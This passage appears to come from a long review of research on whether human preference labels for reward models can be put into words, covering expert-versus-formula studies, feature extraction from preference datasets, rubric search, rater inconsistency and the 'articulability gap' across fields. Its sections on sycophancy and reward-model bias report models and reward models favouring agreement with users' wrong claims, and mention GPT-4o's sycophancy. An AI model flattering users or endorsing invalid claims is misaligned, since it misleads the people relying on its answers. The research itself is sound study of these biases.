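The meta-analysis also complicates the advice to give people feedback. In the experiments where people could learn, telling them the outcome of each judgement produced no detectable benefit, but telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did help. These experiments averaged about 100 practice trials, whereas a chick sexer handles a million chicks a year, so people may still learn from outcomes if they see enough of them. But for a developer with a limited training budget, explaining what makes an answer wrong is probably more useful than giving a score.

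### Experts and formulas in hiring

Hiring is a harder test for experts, because a formula can draw on what happened to earlier recruits. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies in which experts and formulas made predictions about the same kind of applicant from test scores, interviews and similar information. The table shows how closely each set of predictions correlated with later outcomes.

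| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and often had more information than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at gathering information but worse at combining it. The result for job performance is the most striking, but the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest statistical correction. Medicine and psychology show a similar pattern. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues analysed 136 studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein count 63 studies in which formulas were better, 8 in which experts were better,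 and 65 that showed no difference.

Most of these formulas either used weights fitted to real outcomes or simply averaged the scores, rather than modelling the expert. Developers can rarely fit weights to outcomes, because they have no later measure of an answer's quality comparable to a recruit's job performance.

A rater could still judge separately whether an answer is accurate, clear and condescending, without having to explain any of these judgements, and a formula could combine them into a score. Karelaia and Hogarth's data give this some support. On tasks with more than three cues, average accuracy was 0.62 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.46 when the experimenter supplied the values. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this isn't a clean comparison. The students who rated every attribute of every college course did choose worse afterwards, but they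 had to combine the ratings themselves, which a formula would do here.

### Where the case against intuition is weaker

Defenders of expert judgement have several replies, and each applies with some force to raters.

Noticing a rare feature does little to raise a correlation, even when the feature is important. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 medical answers contain a fatal dose. A formula that has no cue for doses but is right about everything else will be right 99% of the time. A doctor who catches all ten but is careless about style may be right only 90% of the time. The formula is more accurate on average, but the developer would be foolish to rely on it alone. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that their method penalizes errors by their squared size, regardless of direction, which may not suit every situation.

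Experts also see exceptions where there are none. Kuncel and colleagues argue that a judge who departs from the usual weights for one candidate is typically making a mistake. A developer could limit these mistakes by letting experts overrule the formula only for defects that someone else can confirm, such as a wrong dose. That restriction would not help with a rare defect of tone, which a second reader might sense but couldn't verify.

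Low values of $C$ may also result more from the experiments than from the judges. Most laboratory studies showed participants only two or three cues, chosen by the experimenters, so participants had little chance to know anything beyond those cues. Many papers didn't report $C$, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero in those cases. They consider this reasonable given how the experimenters generated the data, but it lowers the average. The average $C$ was 0.13 where people had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.03 where they were given the cues. A rater reading a poem has to find the cues too, since no one can list everything there is to notice.

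A formula can also fail when circumstances change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that job requirements have been quite stable, and that a formula keeps working reasonably well unless a cue switches from good to bad, which they say nobody has observed in hiring. Such a switch seems much more likely in writing, because fresh images turn into clichés, and a language model trained to produce a fresh image may itself make everyone tired of it. Readers can notice the change before anyone has updated the formula.

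The most serious problem is that the lens model equation needs an outcome, and much writing doesn't have one. Nobody can calculate $r$ or $C$ for the two goldfish poems without first deciding whose opinion counts as the truth. Researchers on creative work use substitutes such as the choices of experts or crowds, but, as with the jams, disagreeing with them isn't necessarily a mistake. Kaufmann and Wittmann separated studies by the kind of outcome they used. The models' lead over the judges was 0.08 where the outcome was objective and 0.03 where it was somebody else's judgement. Only four tasks used somebody else's judgement, and the uncertainty around the 0.03 runs from −0.19 to 0.25, so the gap between the two figures is not evidence of a real difference.

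Without an outcome to check the choices against, a developer can still do part of the analysis by fitting a formula to one rater's choices, finding the pairs where the rater departed from it, and presenting those pairs again some weeks later. If the rater made the same unusual choices again, that would rule out guessing, though not taste or bias, and give the developer a short list of pairs worth examining more closely.

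### Drawing out what experts do not volunteer

The critical decision method, an interview technique from Klein's field of research, is one way to examine experts' unexplained judgements. Kahneman and Klein describe how Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used it in 1993 with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants even before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how.

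The interviewers asked the nurses what they had noticed in specific incidents. They inferred the cues from these accounts, much as Biederman and Shiffrar inferred the shape rule from the regions that Carlson circled. They did not expect the nurses to explain their own thinking correctly. The interviews produced a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who reasoned from general medical knowledge could have misread them. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and a training programme for new nurses followed.

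An obvious weakness of the method is that people may remember the infants who turned out to be ill better than the false alarms. Agreement from a second group of nurses does not solve this, because they may share the same memories and beliefs. Someone still has to check each cue against infants' records.

A developer could test a rater's explanation with an experiment. Suppose a novelist prefers one condolence letter to another and can only say that it feels sincere. An interviewer could ask where in the letter that impression began, and the novelist might point to a sentence that mentions a small habit of the person who died. An editor could then remove such details from some letters and add them to others, and the developer could ask the novelist to compare the new versions without saying what had changed. If the novelist tends to prefer the letters with these details, the details affect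 the choice. If not, the novelist has given a plausible reason that isn't the real one.

Interviews and edited letters take far more time than labels, so they would suit a few dozen experts better than thousands of crowd workers. They would also be wasted on people who never had the chance to learn the skill. The nurses were worth interviewing because blood tests had shown they were right. A developer would want similar evidence, such as a record of choices that later readers agreed with, before spending an afternoon asking one novelist about a feeling about a letter.

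## What unexplained preference labels turn out to contain

Most preference labels come from thousands of people whom nobody will interview, but an analyst can still search their choices in bulk for traits that the preferred answers share. If the analyst finds such traits, the preferences are articulable in hindsight.

### From bare labels to descriptions

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven datasets without deciding beforehand which traits to look for.

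Movva and colleagues first compared the answers without using the labels. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracting one list from the other captures how the two answers differ. The individual numbers in the result are not interpretable, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct the result from a handful of features. The network had 32 features but could use only about four for a typical pair, so each feature came to represent a contrast that recurs in many pairs. For the goldfish poems, a "regular rhyme" feature would be positive if the first poem rhymed more, negative if the second did, and zero if they rhymed equally.

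In the second step, a language model reads five pairs of answers with a high value of one feature and writes a short description of the contrast, such as "uses emojis". Another model then reads 300 new pairs and picks the answer in each that better fits the description. A description is kept only if these choices correlate with the feature's actual values. For votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers, 22 of the 32 features had descriptions that passed this test.

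Only the third step uses the labels. It fits a regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, controlling for length. The table gives some of the results, including two from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices.

| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in chance of winning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
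| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of a list | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

To find out how much of the raters' behaviour such features account for, Movva and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a preferred answer above a rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Across five of the datasets, a formula using only the features averaged 0.672, while a reward model trained on the full texts averaged 0.766. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. (That is the average of the five datasets' own percentages, so it differs slightly from what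 the two means would give.)

They also compared the features with the reasons that some Community Alignment raters had written. A judge model matched 60.4% of 5,000 explanations to at least one of the four features most active in the response pair, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The test is loose because an explanation can match a feature on the same subject even if it expresses the opposite preference. For example, an explanation praising a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The test also can't show whether the explanations were the raters' real reasons.

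### Clear preferences that a developer would not want

Dislike of refusals was the largest effect in the Arena data. In the comparisons where this feature was strongest, one model had usually declined a toxic request, the other had often supplied the unsafe content, and the voter had nearly always picked the second model. Many of these voters could easily have given a specific, true reason, such as "It wouldn't do what I asked," so filtering labels by their explanations would have kept theirs.

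Movva and colleagues instead swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models on which guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Scores on the rest of the benchmark stayed within the margin of error. The new safety accuracy is still poor, but the researchers changed only a small number of labels to reach it. They used the analysis to find the preference, but judged for themselves that it was a bad one to train on.

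The examples in Community Alignment suggest that raters disliked responses about sustainability because the topic was irrelevant to the request. When a beginner asked for help building a website, one response advised considering the environmental impact of an online presence, and raters sensibly chose another. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Although each choice may be sound, a reward model trained on them may learn to penalize any mention of the environment, even in reply to someone who asked about it.

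Preferences also conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and Chatbot Arena data but less likely in HH-RLHF, so pooling the datasets mixes conflicting training signals. Within Community Alignment, most raters prefer lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. This difference looks like a matter of taste. Learning the preference separately for each rater, from up to 16 of their conversations, improved AUC by as much as 1.1%.

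Using an autoencoder to find what drives preferences has an advantage over asking a language model why people chose as they did. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) takes the more direct approach, in which a model proposes principles that might explain individual choices and the method then groups and tests them. Movva and colleagues compared the ten strongest features from each method on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 predicted the labels to a statistically significant degree, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method missed the Arena voters' dislike of refusals and their liking for formatting. It tended to produce principles such as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity", which sounds right but could explain almost any choice. The students who wrote about jam may also have given reasons of this kind.

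### A rubric that imitates a reward model

OpenAI researchers have used a different method to describe what a reward model has learned. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present ARGO, which searches for a rubric that makes a judge model choose as the reward model does. This tests whether preferences are articulable to a judge model. One language model writes candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to many pairs. The search then looks for the rubric that minimizes

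$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\mathrm{RM}}(A \succ B \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{judge}}(A \succ B \mid x, \text{rubric})\right)\right]$$

which is the average distance between the reward model's probability that A is better and the judge's. If the reward model gives the looser goldfish poem a 73% chance and the judge agrees, the penalty is zero. It is 0.11 if the rubric leaves the judge undecided at 50%, and 0.46 if the judge gives the looser poem only 27%. Reinforcement learning trains the rubric writer toward lower penalties, and after each round ARGO rewrites its instructions in light of what worked.

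Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models, one trained on choices by people resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on choices by experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. In the general users' rubric, relevance comes first, followed by concrete products such as code or lists, which are "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Accuracy comes fourth. The rubric also includes a preference for a confident tone and for answers that accept the user's premise, and a tendency to penalize caution. In the experts' rubric, doing exactly what the user requested with few extras comes first and accuracy second. Answers score lower if they invent details or claim the model has done things it hasn't, such as sending an email. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't come only from differences between the people. Still, the general users' rubric describes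 a mild form of the sycophancy that OpenAI found in GPT-4o.

For general users, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, while rubrics trained on the users' raw labels reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the reward model, so 76% is not the share of human choices that a rubric can reproduce. They think the reward model smooths over noise in the raw labels, which matches the finding that a formula fitted to a clinician's judgements is steadier than the clinician. But smoothing may remove sound judgements that few raters share along with guesses, because it can't distinguish between them.

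Early in training, the rubrics for the experts contained elaborate rules, such as a cap on the total score if an answer cited an invented source. Later versions dropped most of these rules and numerical weights, left the judge to combine the criteria, and matched the reward model better. The criteria are explicit, but the judge model weighs them in a way nobody has written down. To find out how much the rubric contributes, a developer would need to run the same judge without one.

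ARGO also found a fault that can be put into words. A reward model trained on people's comparisons of web pages preferred a page with a stronger layout even though its buttons were broken, and the rubric likewise ranked visual layout above working parts. Sodhi and colleagues have not yet trained models on edited rubrics, so it is unknown whether deleting such a criterion would produce a better language model.

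### Ratings with no stable preference behind them

Both methods look for patterns across many choices, so neither can tell whether a particular rater had a preference in the first place. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, sort ratings into four kinds:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question, months apart, were almost unrelated.
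- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater forms on the spot, and different wording can reverse it.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from the task itself, for example when a rater misreads the scale.
- A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

In PRISM, people scored answers from 1 to 100, and sometimes the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores were less than 15 points apart in about 80% of these cases. In the other 19.9%, they differed by 34 points on average. Just over a quarter of the people had at least one gap of 15 points or more.

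The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. They classed 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as measurement artifacts and one case as a genuine but unsettled view. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and later 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

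In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful it would be to answer a request. Among those who rated similar requests, 91% gave scores at least 15 points apart at least once. Not all of these gaps show inconsistency, because in four of the seven pairs that the researchers studied closely, one request was more harmful than the other and a careful rater should have scored them differently. The other three pairs are a fairer test of consistency because they asked for the same thing in different words.

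| Request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to examine an app for security flaws | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The last two rows have similar rates of inconsistency but would affect a reward model differently. Differences in individual ratings nearly cancel out for the security question, but for the reactor, raters score one wording systematically higher than the other, and adding more raters would not remove that difference.

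Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge limits to these tests. They classified the 44 cases using their own judgment of what a person could plausibly care about, and because they examined only inconsistent ratings, they can't say how common non-attitudes are overall. One researcher decided which PluriHarms requests were equivalent, and there were only seven pairs. Both datasets also use scores rather than choices between two answers, so a person whose scores drift by 30 points from one day to the next may still pick the same answer every time the two appear together. PRISM's raters compared several models' answers at a time, so the score for a greeting could depend on the other answers shown.

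Consistent labels aren't necessarily useful. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can give the same labels when shown the same responses again, even though they are judging different qualities.

A filter that keeps only explained preferences would remove many non-attitudes, because someone who scores a greeting at random has no reason to give. But it could still keep constructed preferences. The person who gave the Kanye West reply both 87 and 54 could have explained the 87 with "balanced" and the 54 with "evasive". Each reason is accurate and easy to check against the text, so the filter would keep both labels.

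### What became of length bias and sycophancy

Before researchers could extract features automatically, they tested for biases they already suspected, the best known of which were length and sycophancy. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, an influential 2023 analysis by Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Many readers concluded that human raters teach models to flatter.

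A large re-examination, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gives a more favorable picture of the raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They had a judge model assess whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it, and compared preferred with rejected answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer endorsed the claim more than the rejected one did, minus how often it endorsed it less, in percentage points.

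| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, and much of that preference is for agreement that is warranted. The exception is Arena's voters, who clearly favoured answers endorsing invalid moral claims. They were often judging replies to their own messages, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers only imagined themselves as the user. This may explain part of the difference, though the datasets also contain different kinds of claims.

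Reinforcement learning can amplify even a weak bias in the labels until it does damage, and a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions that each model could answer correctly. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers tried to remove this tendency by deleting one direction from the models' internal activity, but this also reduced agreement with users who were right.

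Replacing the raters with written criteria would not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model against rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. Compared with a model trained on rubrics that played those values down, it was about 3 percentage points more likely to endorse claims it should have challenged. The effect is modest, but it came from explicit criteria that most people would approve of if they read them.

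Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model still favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that bias, penalized them. On school mathematics problems, the newer models were less likely to score a correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was wordy. Deleting a single direction worked better for length than for sycophancy. In the older model, it reduced the correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07.

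The overcorrection shows that researchers can identify a bias without knowing how much of it to remove. Longer answers often contain more evidence and detail, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences should be independent of length. In the formal model's terms, length is partly bias and partly merit, in proportions that vary by question.

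### The third that the features miss

The features that Movva and colleagues found account for about two-thirds of the reward model's gain. Their results for the separate datasets suggest that much of the remaining third has a more ordinary explanation than tacit preferences.

| AUC | Reward model | Plain embeddings | Features | Features' share of reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
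| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The middle column comes from a simple formula applied to the 1,536 numbers before the autoencoder compresses them. On average, it achieves 77% of the reward model's gain. The formula therefore already misses 23 of the 33 points that the features miss, and using the autoencoder to get readable features loses only 10 more.

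Context probably accounts for part of the 23. The formula gives each feature one fixed weight per dataset, so it can't represent a trait that helps in one conversation and hurts in another. For example, evasiveness is a fault when someone asks about a recipe but a merit when someone asks for help with a crime. Anyone can state that rule, but the formula can't use it. HH-RLHF contains both kinds of request, which may be why the features do so badly on it.

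The 67% could also overstate how much the feature descriptions convey, because the formula used the features' numerical values instead. A judge model given only the phrase "uses emojis" would lack any further information in the numerical value.

Some traits may be too subtle for a short list to capture. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had language models propose named dimensions along which people might choose. Ten such dimensions predicted people's choices about moral dilemmas and films 7 to 8 points better than ten random directions did. Fifteen dimensions, including conciseness, structure and clarity, accounted for only 6% of the variation in language models' answers. But this measure uses answers drawn at random from the whole collection, so much of the remaining 94% may be differences in topic, which raters wouldn't face when comparing two answers to the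 same prompt.

Unexplained labels may also contain biases that nobody has described yet, and researchers keep finding more of them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks beyond coarse traits such as length and finds that reward models favour redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also respond to how closely a text resembles the style of a particular language model. The correlations are weak, averaging around 0.1, though some reach 0.2 to 0.4. A rater would be unlikely to mention such a resemblance, and an analyst reading pairs of answers might well miss it.

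The best evidence here for tacit merit comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising lawyers judged legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Those levels provided a benchmark independent of the lawyers' labels. The lawyers' judgments matched the intended order 66.9% of the time when they compared two documents directly, but 54.2% when they scored documents against detailed rubrics written by legal experts, which took more than twice as long. The lawyers evidently noticed something that the rubrics did not capture, which may have been quality that is hard to put into words. But the levels came from different prompts to the same model, and if the better prompts also produced longer documents, a simple preference for length would account for some of the agreement.

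The remaining third is also only a third of what a reward model can predict. A reward model trained on everyone's labels learns little about merits that only a few skilled raters notice, so this calculation leaves them out.

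## Predicting real-world choices from written criteria and from the texts themselves

When a reward model outperforms a list of features, the result is hard to interpret, because a longer or better list might have done as well. Spangher and colleagues therefore searched for the best written criteria they could find, estimated how much value the search had missed, and then compared the criteria with a model trained directly on texts and labels. They call the remaining difference the *articulability gap*, where "articulable" means articulable to a judge model.

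### Judgements that nobody made for a researcher

Their dataset, CreativePreferences, has 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, which they turned into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They didn't hire raters. They recorded what had already happened to each text, and sorted the outcomes into three kinds:

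- *Gatekeeper verdicts*, where someone accepts or rejects a text, such as a paper submitted to a conference.
- *Expert selections*, where editors or judges pick the best texts from a pool, as with a prize.
- *Community votes*, which add up many people's upvotes, citations or clicks.

About 219 million of the judgements in CreativePreferences are reactions to news organizations' tweets, and 76 million are votes on jokes. Only 16 million are individually recorded decisions. Other datasets have reached a similar size from a single source. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) presented over 250 million votes on captions for the New Yorker's cartoon contest. CreativePreferences is more unusual for its breadth than for its size, since it uses the same method for mathematical answers and short stories.

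### Three predictors

For each task, three predictors try to tell the rewarded texts from the others.

- The first uses only *programs*, which a language model wrote. One of them rates a story's plot by its length, its paragraphs, and whether words ending in "-ed" and "-ing" become more frequent after the opening third.
- The second adds *rubrics*. A judge model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, reads the text and one criterion at a time, such as whether the rhythm holds when the story is read aloud. It answers 1, 0.5, 0 or "no evidence". A further model learns from the labels how to combine these scores with those of the programs.
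- The third, the *full model*, is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on the texts and labels themselves. It can also see the criterion scores if they help.

Spangher and colleagues call the programs "verifiable", but their own audit found that only 17 of 940 program features run a real check, and all 17 are software tests on code changes. Nearly all the rest measure surface properties such as length. One advantage of the rubrics over a written rubric is that labels determine how much each criterion counts, so nobody had to state those weights in words.

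The researchers compare the predictors by AUC:

$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} \qquad \text{articulable share} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

Here "criteria" means programs and rubrics together. The share is a fraction of what the full model can predict, so any merit the full model failed to learn is counted in neither the share nor the remainder.

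### Criteria that the search missed

The researchers had several language models examine texts that the current list of criteria mispredicted and propose additions. They then merged duplicates, kept the criteria that improved prediction, and repeated the process. They also drew on 53,413 criteria collected from rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. For upvotes on short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve seemed to be levelling off at 0.668.

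A search can level off because it keeps looking in the same places. To allow for this, Spangher and colleagues borrowed capture-recapture, a method for estimating how many species an ecologist has yet to see. If most of today's butterflies belong to species already in the notebook, few species probably remain. If half are new, many do. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of the last round's proposals that were new, and $G$ the AUC that the whole search added. Then

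$$\text{value still missing} \le G \times \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For story upvotes, $G$ was 0.015 and $\mu$ was 0.367, so the missing criteria should be worth at most 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633, or about 0.009. The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. A rare but excellent criterion that no model proposed would make this bound too low.

How well the bound works is less clear than the main text suggests. According to a footnote, it held at all 30 points where the researchers cut a search short and compared the bound with what later rounds found. In the appendix's results for the same kind of test, it held at 18 of 30 points, with two borderline cases. Most failures came early in a search, and from the third round on it held in 13 of 16 cases.

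As a harder test, the researchers ran three published methods for finding criteria on the same data. On ten of thirteen tasks, the extra criteria added more than the bound had allowed for. The researchers then added those criteria to their own before applying the bound, which reduced the average share of predictable preference that the criteria missed from 38% to 21%.

### Clues that have nothing to do with quality

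The full model can exploit anything in the text that correlates with the label. In an early version of a cartoon-caption task, the editors' picks had curly quotation marks and the other captions did not. A simple probe using such differences reached an AUC of 0.996, which fell to 0.730 after a first round of cleaning. The low-scoring "stories" included 1,957 that either were a moderator's removal notice or contained one.

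Spangher and colleagues looked for spurious features in three ways. They scrambled the words of a text to see whether a criterion still worked, which would mean that it depended on vocabulary or length and not on, say, a plot twist. They checked whether a criterion still predicted anything among texts that shared a suspect feature, such as topic or date. They also used a language model to judge whether a feature measured the quality of the work or how it was collected. Depending on the feature, they then deleted it from the text, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its influence from the predictors' scores.

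The researchers tested the audit by adding a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. The audit caught both criteria that relied on the mark, including one disguised as a point of comic craft. The scrambling test alone missed both. The researchers acknowledge that no test can settle whether a feature such as length is part of quality, and they treat the last step as a decision that others can dispute.

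They also withdrew the task of predicting whether a patent claim would survive, after noticing that the supporting documents given to every predictor nearly revealed the answer. The results for law therefore rest mainly on letters from the public to regulators about proposed rules.

### The arithmetic for one task

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post stories in reply to a prompt and readers vote on them. Before correction for spurious features, the written criteria reach an AUC of 0.665 and the full model reaches 0.792. Chance is 0.5, so the criteria account for 0.165 of the full model's 0.292 gain over chance, an articulable share of 57%. With the other methods' criteria and the allowance for missing criteria, the AUC from criteria rises to 0.712 and the share to 73%.

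Removing spurious features also narrows the gap, by lowering the full model's score. Its AUC fell by 0.05 as the researchers removed up to 70 such features, and was trending toward 0.73. The raw gap was 0.127, so spurious features that they could name may account for about 40% of it. Comparing 0.73 with the criteria's 0.712 would leave the criteria missing only 8% of what is predictable. That figure is too low, because the criteria's own score may also depend partly on spurious features. Spangher and colleagues put the missing share at 34–43%, and the upper figure matches the raw calculation. A gap probably exists on this task, but its estimated size depends on the corrections applied, so these should be reported with it.

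### Results by field

Written criteria capture at least 85% of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review, with the largest gaps in fiction and peer review. Surprisingly, criteria capture about 85% of what is predictable in joke upvotes. The strongest criteria for humour concern how shareable a joke is and how it sets up a false expectation. Programs do badly on humour, capturing only about a third of what the criteria do.

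In some of the easy cases, it makes sense that written criteria predict choices well. Moderators who remove jokes are enforcing posted rules, and there the criteria reach 0.904, compared with 0.923 for the full model. In mathematics, checking an answer for correctness did little to predict whether the asker would accept it (an AUC of 0.55 at most), while criteria such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" reached 0.65 to 0.66. Askers apparently want an explanation they can follow, which is a preference that is easy to put into words.

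However, results vary a lot within each field, which the averages don't show. The table uses the comparison with the other methods' criteria, which covers fewer tasks and gives lower shares for some of them.

| Task | Who decided | Criteria, with allowance | Full model | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-read BBC articles | Crowd | 0.827 | 0.822 | 0% |
| Joke upvotes | Crowd | 0.734 | 0.747 | 5% |
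| Story upvotes | Crowd | 0.712 | 0.792 | 27% |
| Citations of a paper | Crowd | 0.766 | 0.884 | 31% |
| Comments that changed a rule | Experts | 0.633 | 0.634 | 1% |
| Papers picked for a conference talk or spotlight | Experts | 0.573 | 0.594 | 22% |
| Comedy show's favourite entries | Experts | 0.579 | 0.732 | 66% |
| Comments that got a reply | Gatekeeper | 0.815 | 0.841 | 8% |
| Press releases that became news | Gatekeeper | 0.692 | 0.774 | 30% |
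| Accepted mathematics answers | Gatekeeper | 0.576 | 0.644 | 47% |

Accepted mathematics answers are barely half articulable here. The average for mathematics also includes competition solutions, where the criteria miss almost nothing. But a language model labeled those solutions by whether they take the same approach as a reference solution, which is a question about method and hardly a preference.

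A small gap can also mean that the text had little to do with the decision. On an earlier and larger sample of comments about proposed rules, every predictor scored about 0.59 at predicting whether the agency would change the rule, and so did a count of the comment's characters. Agencies mostly decide rule by rule, so the comments contain almost no information about the outcome that written criteria could miss.

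### Experts' choices look easier to articulate than crowds'

Across 28 tasks, Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria captured the largest share of what was predictable in expert selections and the smallest share in community votes. The differences between the three kinds of judgement were statistically significant (p = 0.011). If tacit preference were mainly a matter of expertise, expert selections should have shown the largest gaps instead. The ordering is the same in peer review, but the differences are small, with criteria capturing 64% of what is predictable about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The difference is much larger in fiction, where editors' best-of lists show no gap and readers' upvotes show the 43% gap worked out above.

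This doesn't necessarily conflict with the research on experts, where professionals had more knowledge outside the listed cues than novices did, because the two kinds of study measure different things. The lens model measures whether a judge knows something about an outcome that the cues leave out. Here the judge's choice is the outcome, and a gap appears only if an 8-billion-parameter model can learn the choice from examples.

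Experts' choices may be very hard to predict from the texts. One of the fiction tasks uses an annual top 50 of very short stories, with only 404 recoverable winners. Every loser had already made the same publication's longlist, which removed the obvious differences in quality. A full model that learns nothing from such data will show no gap, however much the editor knows. Spangher and colleagues reply that, over all tasks, the share missed is barely correlated with how predictable the task is (0.09). This makes the objection less likely as a general account, but it could still hold for individual tasks.

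The ordering is also fragile. In the comparison with the other methods' criteria, the average share missed is about 16% for crowd votes, 23% for expert selections and 28% for gatekeepers' verdicts, which makes crowd votes the *most* articulable. But the experts' average falls to about 9% without one task, in which the staff of a television comedy show picked 80 winners from 924 entries to a hashtag game. Because removing one of the thirteen tasks reverses the order of crowds and experts, the data can't establish an ordering. The safer conclusion is that expertise does not reliably produce a larger gap, at least in data of this kind.

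### Collective knowledge or leftover popularity

Within each kind of judgement, tasks with more judges per decision tended to have larger gaps (a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a community. Readers on a forum might share a sense of which openings have become overused, although no single reader could list them.

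A less interesting explanation is popularity. Votes depend on who sees a text, which depends on timing, placement and earlier votes. On a mathematics forum, when two people had answered the same question, the earlier answer scored higher in 67.3% of cases, while the longer answer scored higher in only 52.9%. The researchers rebalanced that dataset. Other tasks have similar problems. For example, a BBC article is more likely to be among the most read if editors put it at the top of the page.

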